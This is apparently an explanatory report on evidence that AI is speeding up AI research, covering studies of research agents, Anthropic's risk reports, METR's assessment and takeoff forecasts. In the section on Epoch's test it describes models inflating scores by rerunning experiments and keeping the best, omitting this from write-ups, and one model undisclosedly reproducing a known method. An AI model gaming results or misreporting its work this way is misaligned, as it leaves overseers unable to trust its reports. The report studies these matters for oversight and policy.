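Chan and colleagues cite a success on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, which stands in for people supervising AI that knows more than they do. Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026 that several AI agents working on this problem in parallel found better solutions than human researchers had in a limited comparison. The work was of research interest and took much longer than a typical benchmark task, but a computer could still score each solution by testing the model it produced.

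*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares human and AI contributions to problems of this kind. An AI method improved on the best human versions of a small graphics-chip program by more than 15%. The experts who set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". By contrast, in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, one of the deepest contributions was Muon, a new training algorithm from human research that cut the time by 21% in October 2024. AI agents were hardly competing then, so Muon shows what kind of idea to look for from AI but is poor evidence that AI can't have one.

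How well AI compares with people also depends on how much each can spend. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. In METR's illustration, the agent is ahead on small budgets and the human on large ones. If real problems follow this pattern, tests with small budgets make AI look better than it would on a project with a large one. If the horizon rose towards the size of a company's research budgets, that would be a useful warning sign, and an outsider could measure the horizon for released models.

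### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested more of the research process in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used for training AI, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

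On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements that fell outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, so a useless method will look like a modest discovery. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such agents would need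 people to check every claim, which could become a bottleneck.

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. None of these models matched the original result, including Fable 5, which Epoch had given the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, and not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

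The comparison is demanding because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and it leaves out researchers who spent the same months on ideas that failed. An ordinary researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen short. This difficulty matters less for judging whether AI can replace a leading lab's researchers, who do find methods like SDPO, than for judging whether AI can speed them up. Epoch has tried only one such method so far, though it plans to try more.

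### Two unpublished questions

AI research is harder to grade when there is no score to beat. One option is to submit AI-written papers to a conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that chooses ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. However, the developers had submitted three papers and the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so three average papers would normally yield about two acceptances.

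Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used stricter judges. They took the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked the paper's own authors to grade the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, access to the open web and $3,000 for running the model.

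The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and fairly similar to their own early ideas.

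Both agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests. An AI reviewer available to the agents repeatedly rejected their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats but never started again, though each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

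To check whether their setup had caused the weaknesses, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The resulting paper still had most of them. This time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample, and another pair might have suited the agents better. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team have also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The team released the reviews so that others could check them. The scores were so low that a somewhat more lenient judge would probably have rejected the papers too.

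Later models still fell short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models that November on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

The contests and the AI safety problem were well specified, meaning that somebody had already decided what the question was and what would count as success. Choosing what to study is a different task, which includes deciding which question is worth months of work, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. That benchmark therefore takes its research directions from human scientists and tests only whether agents can carry them out.

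AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and would be automated first. Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by May 2026 AI had automated a major component of AI research, because it wrote the code and increasingly tested and checked it too. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the claim, but experiments with agents support what he says about engineering.

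METR found a similar difference in unreleased models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

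In OpenAI's most striking example, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded prompt, and it trained the smaller Luna model in specific skills after Luna's initial training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The prompt told Sol to find the right settings, select chips, start the training script and check that everything was running. This may have saved weeks of work, but here too, people had already decided that Luna should exist and what it was for.

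If choosing what to study is the last thing people do better than AI, then AI learning to do it could be the most important development before a fast takeoff. Until then, if these choices took people a tenth of the time each project takes now, they would limit the speed-up to ten times.

Better choices would also save computing power. Suppose that one in a hundred of an AI's ideas works, and that every idea takes the same amount of computing to test. If the AI learned to choose ideas well enough that one in ten worked, the same computers would produce ten times as many discoveries. Writing code faster would not have this effect if the computers were already busy. An outsider who tracked only chip counts or coding benchmarks would not see the improvement.

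There are reasons to expect this ability to arrive gradually. The agents' first hypotheses were already good, and their AI reviewer already recognized that many of the faults it found in the drafts were reasons to reject them. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. A graded score like the one used in the two papers could rise from 1 to 3 or 4 before an agent produced anything worth publishing, which would warn whoever was running such tests.

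The same evidence suggests how AI agents' research judgment could improve quickly. If a developer had an AI judge that reliably recognized good research, it could use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues think this could bring rapid progress, but both papers in their study were bad, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. A developer that built a reliable judge might improve its agents' judgment within a few months. The engineering would already be in place, so the effect on research could be almost immediate, and at first only the developer would know.

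Research might also speed up a lot without any of this. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended rather than aimed at improving known scores. Where results are easy to score, a company with enough computers can make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. Choosing which ideas to try may also not be the last obstacle. Epoch's models failed even when they had the answer, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

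### Scale and secrecy

AI companies do research at a much larger scale than any of these experiments. A company with 100,000 GPUs would use up Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours in under two minutes. OpenRSI, a project that plans much bigger tests, lists sample tasks that need about 5,800 to 20,900 GPU-hours per run, or at most 13 minutes on the same 100,000 GPUs. Some methods work only at large scale, so neither agents with small compute budgets nor outside researchers can discover them.

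Neither Epoch nor Kirgis and colleagues tested a large research organization made up of AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could call on helpers, but each run produced one paper. If each run had a 1% chance of producing an excellent paper, a hundred independent runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The runs would probably not be independent, though, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone would also have to identify any excellent papers among the hundred.

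Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who had no access to the company's strongest model. Epoch's result for Fable 5 may therefore understate what Anthropic's own staff could do at the time. Developers can also test models before releasing them.

Outsiders also can't reuse an old test on each new model. Once a discovery is public, later models may learn it in training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with SDPO. Each fair test of whether AI can make a discovery needs a new, unpublished result that people have already found, and the companies building the models have the most of these.

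## What measurements inside AI companies show

An AI company can also look for an acceleration in its own records, which cover the performance of every model it has trained, including unreleased ones, and how many people and chips each took to make. Anthropic is the best-documented case. In 2026 it published two reports on the risks from its models, opened many of its records to METR, an outside evaluator, and described its position to investors in two securities filings. These documents show roughly when Anthropic, METR and the public each learned that research was speeding up.

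### The February risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the models. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence didn't support it. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a no. METR had also found in its own research that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

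A small survey of employees could easily miss an acceleration that began in one or two teams. For example, if a company asked 15 randomly chosen employees whether AI could do their job and all of them said no, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of its staff would say yes.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up before full automation. A company can double its pace while people still do an essential part of every project.

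According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic was already monitoring for signs of acceleration but did not make that evidence public. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise since the model's release. The lack of public reports is useful evidence only for a model that customers can use.

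### Eight times as much code

By then, Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before. In July, METR (2026) calculated how this could affect a researcher's total output. The effect depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work.

In one case, code is of little use without other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. As coding gets easier, researchers shift time to that work and spend at most about a third as long on coding as before. To produce about eight times as much code, they must therefore write it at least 23 times as fast. Overall, they get 2.75 times as much done. In the other case, extra code substitutes well for other work, and researchers spend about 1.9 times as long on coding. They then need to write code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same eightfold increase.

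The same eightfold rise in output is therefore consistent with very different gains in coding speed. To tell the cases apart, a company would have to record how its researchers spend their time. Those records would let it measure labour uplift, but it would still need to know how much the extra work had improved the models.

### A factor just below two

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. It said that its research was significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), detected noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best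 tests had become too easy for its models. (The same commentary mentions that one of the company's safety filters, for chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. Owners do not always find faults in their own systems quickly.)

The factor of two mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its update to this threshold, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is automation rather than an acceleration in computing power or some other input.

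METR read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure of its answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

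This seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A statement that the factor was below two accurately reported the central estimate, but it hid how close the company was to its own alarm threshold. In November METR concluded that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold with the models it had on July 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's view that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

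### What METR examined

Between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try out the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't public, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions.

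The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so that it could chart unreleased models alongside released ones. It then compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The table gives METR's result and some other estimates of the same change.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
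|---|---|
| METR, main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing a recent Haiku model | about 1.7 times |
| METR staff's overall judgment | about 2 times |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of question difficulty. Changing that assumption moves the result between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's staff also relied on evidence they could not publish. Most of them settled on about two, though some disagreed, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

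METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading. Whether the pace has risen by 40% or by 90% depends on which explanation is right, and an outsider can't easily tell.

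The factor also depends on the reference period. Anthropic's policy uses the company's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR uses the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, when the company may have been progressing unusually slowly. The chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 20 points a year without much help from AI, the factor under its policy would be 1.45.

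### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, so this can't explain the acceleration. It thinks AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. This is a guess, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

In the interviews, one researcher said that staff once left some ideas untested because programming each experiment could take two days, and that with AI they now test far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. dprkay, the forum user who replotted the chart, found that a third researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic had redacted it, so readers can't assess it.

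The rate at which Anthropic's models improve rose from 15 points a year to 29. If 80% means AI's share of that increase, AI accounts for about 11 of the 14 extra points, and the rate without it would be about 18. AI would then make present research about 1.6 times as fast, even though the models improve almost twice as fast as they used to. Anthropic's statement in August compared its research with what it would be without AI, while its threshold concerns the change from the past. Part of the apparent disagreement between the company and METR could come from using different comparisons.

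According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. METR's details about bottlenecks are redacted, as are its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and its material on forecasts.

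METR could still disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticized redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has some reason to be lenient, though in this case METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to Anthropic.

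Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The best evidence that research is accelerating may be hard to publish because it may include details of the methods that are accelerating it.

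### The two filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about important risks. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

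The pace of research need not have changed during those eight days, because Anthropic's policy applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. A revised forecast is enough to cross the threshold. That makes the threshold more useful as an early warning, since a company that waited for proof would start its precautions later. It also gives the company a good deal of discretion, because two honest people with the same data could disagree by months about when the threshold was crossed.

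### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues in three steps that doubling the pace with AI's help requires very large gains in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the software improvements that make this power go further, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of 1 unit of progress a year. If progress has doubled to 2 units and computing still supplies 0.5, software must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

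Next, researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With experiments held constant, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. That gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips made up for the growing difficulty. When progress speeds up, the easy improvements run out sooner, but the number of people still grows at its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, and it has to help more and more for as long as the faster pace lasts. Cotra concludes that the uplift today is perhaps 10, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

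Cotra doesn't spell out the arithmetic for this step, but it could work as follows. Suppose each year of ordinary software progress makes the next improvement take 2.4 times as much labour, and hiring normally keeps up. If software progresses 2.5 times as fast for four months, it makes ten months of progress at the old rate, six more than usual. Those six extra months multiply the labour needed by the square root of 2.4, or about 1.55. A 2.5-fold pace required an uplift of 2.5², or 6.25, at the start, so sustaining it now requires 6.25 × 1.55, or about 9.7. After a full year at that pace, the required uplift would be about 23.

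The first step also greatly affects the answer. The table below applies the first two steps to several of the figures METR considered possible, assuming that software previously supplied half of all progress.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
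| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The square root is also a guess. With software progressing 2.5 times as fast, the uplift would be 4 if labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, and nearly 16 if those shares were reversed. If the company had greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, less of the speed-up would have to come from labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the public can't see the full breakdown.

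Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji. In METR's wider survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's staff have better models than most of those respondents, but their figure is also for speed rather than value. The match between the calculated 10 and the reported 12 is weak confirmation, because the calculation could easily have given 4 or 20.

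Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

If the reasoning is even roughly right, labour uplift is an earlier sign of a takeoff than the overall pace of progress. By the time the pace has risen by 30%, a change barely detectable on METR's chart, researchers may already be getting more than twice as much done. But uplift is harder to measure, because companies have long records of test scores while nobody has a good record of how much useful research a person does in a day.

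### From 1% to 26%

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. During those five months, the public saw mainly new products.

If 26% of the work that people used to do now takes no time, and the rest takes as long as before, research is 1.35 times as fast. To reach a tenfold labour uplift, people would also have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast, with AI helping them. The 26% could include work that nobody would have done without AI, such as extra experiments, in which case the company would have saved less than 26% of the time.

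It's hard to predict from two points when the share would approach 100%. If it rises in a straight line, it gains 5 percentage points a month and reaches 100% in November 2027. But automation may follow an S-curve, in which the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) grow by a constant factor each month. The odds rose from 1:99 in March to 26:74 in August, doubling about once a month. If that continued, the share would pass 90% in January 2027. A post by Todd that Mowshowitz quotes extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic could tell these curves apart within a month or two from its next few figures, but outsiders have to wait until it publishes them.

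### What outsiders could have seen

Over the past year, the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose only about 1.3 times as fast as its earlier trend. That ratio is close to METR's figure for all developers, and measurement error could explain the speedup. Someone who had only this index might reasonably have thought that little had changed.

Anthropic's released models looked more like a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview than a lasting acceleration. The unreleased models changed that impression by adding later points above the old slope. They were not necessarily far ahead of what customers had. dprkay notes that two of them share dates with public models and differ from those models by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. They were useful mostly because they filled in and extended a very short series.

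Companies can also use AI differently from the public even when both have the same model. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own AI use as an ordinary user has. The figure is rough, but a company that runs thousands of agents on a research problem will learn things about a model that no customer can.

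Any effect on research is also delayed, because staff need time to learn what a new model is good for and the next model then takes months to train. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. If so, an average over the whole year would understate the pace at the end of it, which is the figure that matters for what happens next. But dprkay also mentions that the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again, and that researchers can't keep doubling their spending on AI for long. Part of the present speed may therefore come from increases that a company can make only once.

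Some public revenue data gave a stronger but misleading signal of acceleration. According to Todd, combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at a steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at a steady 10, and the total sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it. If one company has revenue of 100 that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows 10-fold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

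The experts were also surprised. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for their surprise, because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that research was speeding up. But outsiders had no way to check these claims, and the companies had commercial reasons to make them.

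### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Naam found that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can reliably do on real tasks. This is a reason to doubt that rising scores will lead to an intelligence explosion. If AI is much worse at a company's actual work than at tests, it may also contribute much less to research than its scores suggest.

This objection mostly still holds after METR's November assessment. The doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to messier ones. Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant abilities of public models become harder to measure as they improve, which also makes it harder to settle the question with better tests.

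A constant gap between charted and real ability would not slow the growth of real ability. If the true time horizon is always a thirty-third of the charted one, which is Naam's figure for OpenAI, real ability is about five doublings behind. Five doublings take about 22 months at 131 days each, or 18 months at the faster rate in METR's November update. So when progress speeds up, people have less time before real ability reaches the charted level. Naam's objection would be strong evidence against an explosion only if the gap widened as scores rose, for example because developers were training for tests at the expense of everything else.

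The later data are stronger evidence against two narrower objections: that AI help hadn't yet sped up the development of better models, and that the apparent speed-up came from one large training run. With the newer unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely than a single jump, though METR has confidently ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation. How much of the change AI caused is still a matter of judgment, and a sceptic can still reasonably prefer the estimate of 1.4.

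### Making an acceleration visible

METR's findings became public because Anthropic volunteered, but Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of figures. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, they suggest reporting the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, measured for example by how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They would also have companies report what is slowing research, such as the time taken by training runs and experiments, so that a regulator could judge whether an acceleration is likely to continue. Companies would also report where they use AI in important research decisions, how they supervise it, and any incidents.

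These reports would go to governments and outside auditors, which would partly solve the trade secrets problem because a regulator could read what Anthropic redacted without giving it to other companies. Chan and colleagues also propose requiring independent third-party evaluations. A legal requirement could take away the company's power, which it has under METR's arrangement, to refuse a request or drop part of the examination. Mowshowitz endorses a more immediate option, which is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

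Existing rules provide little of this. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators to report. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. California's SB 53, already in force, has similar rules with a 15-day deadline. But a doubling in the pace of research is not an incident, so a company could go through one without having to report anything under those deadlines.

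SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law lets each developer decide what to measure, and an assessment can address catastrophic risk without considering a partial acceleration, as Anthropic's February report did. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold reached the public in a document for investors, which a company that isn't selling shares to the public would not have had to file.

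The timing of reports matters as well as their content. Anthropic's two risk reports came out six months apart, and METR published its review of each about three months later. In the power-law example, research took nine months to go from two times to ten times its original pace. If the first doubling had come just after one risk report, people relying on the next report would have had three months to respond before research reached the tenfold pace, and people waiting for METR's review would have had none.

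## What forecasters expected to see first

Forecasters outside the companies had no access to these records. They had to predict what the world would look like shortly before a fast takeoff, and by late 2026 enough had happened to check some of their predictions.

### A test based on world output

Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before very powerful AI arrived. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, turned this into a test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (By this test a takeoff can count as fast even if it lasts for years.)

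World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. It would have to grow by 19% a year to double in four years, roughly twice as fast as China grew during its boom. Anyone could notice growth that fast without seeing a company's records.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it at about 85% by this test and about 70% by a more intuitive definition of takeoff speed. Critics objected that the test requires AI to be hugely important to the economy for years before it becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as doubling world output. AI Impacts looked for times when the economy had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found none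 since about 3000 BC, though estimates of ancient output are very rough.

Economic output can fail to provide warning of a takeoff even if AI improves without any jump. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this with simple arithmetic. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, that human output stays constant, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

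| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% of human output | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 100% | just under 2 times |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 1.1 times |

Takeoff is fast rather than slow if AI output grows by more than about threefold each year. If it grows tenfold each year, the only early sign in world output is about 12% of extra growth over four years, roughly as much as ordinary growth adds.

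### Davidson's estimates

In 2023, Tom Davidson gave probabilities for how long takeoff would last, measured as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. He did the same for tasks in AI research alone. Both sets of probabilities assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks |
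|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The first column has the higher probabilities because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would be doing more than 20% of AI research. His conservative guess was that AI would then make AI research about 1.3 times as fast, and his somewhat aggressive guess was 1.8 times.

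Davidson stressed that these numbers were not robust, because they depend on how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do every task. If his middle estimate of that requirement were 100,000 times lower, the chance of AI going from 20% to 100% of tasks within a year would be about 40%. He also thought AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, while businesses would need about ten to put it to work.

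### What AI researchers said

Surveys of AI researchers show more doubt. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Grace's team asked some of them to judge the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In a larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, a little over half of those who received the question gave the argument at least an even chance.

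These answers are limited evidence of whether respondents expected warning, because the question starts from a point where AI already does nearly all research. A respondent could think an intelligence explosion very likely and still expect decades of visible acceleration before that point.

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems best at coding and research for internal use, out of public view. The sample was small and not random, but many of these researchers would have been among the first to know about such systems.

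### The laboratory before the economy

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web wrote that month. Their combined revenue had grown between five and six times in a year but was still only about 0.1% of world output. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

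METR, meanwhile, estimated that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled. AI is therefore changing AI research before the wider economy, and by a larger margin than Davidson expected. In 2023 he associated a research speed-up of 1.3 to 1.8 times with AI that could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue was about 1% of that. Customers may get much more value than they pay for, and many businesses have not yet used what AI can already do, but these two factors would have to explain a hundredfold difference.

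This counts against Christiano's prediction about the economy but supports his prediction about research fairly well. A doubling in the pace of research has come before a tenfold increase, as he expected, but without the economic transformation that was supposed to warn everybody. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing 5.5-fold a year and represented all AI output, the first one-year doubling of world output would start in early 2030, by the arithmetic above. AI would have added only about 29% to world output by then, so the takeoff would count as fast.

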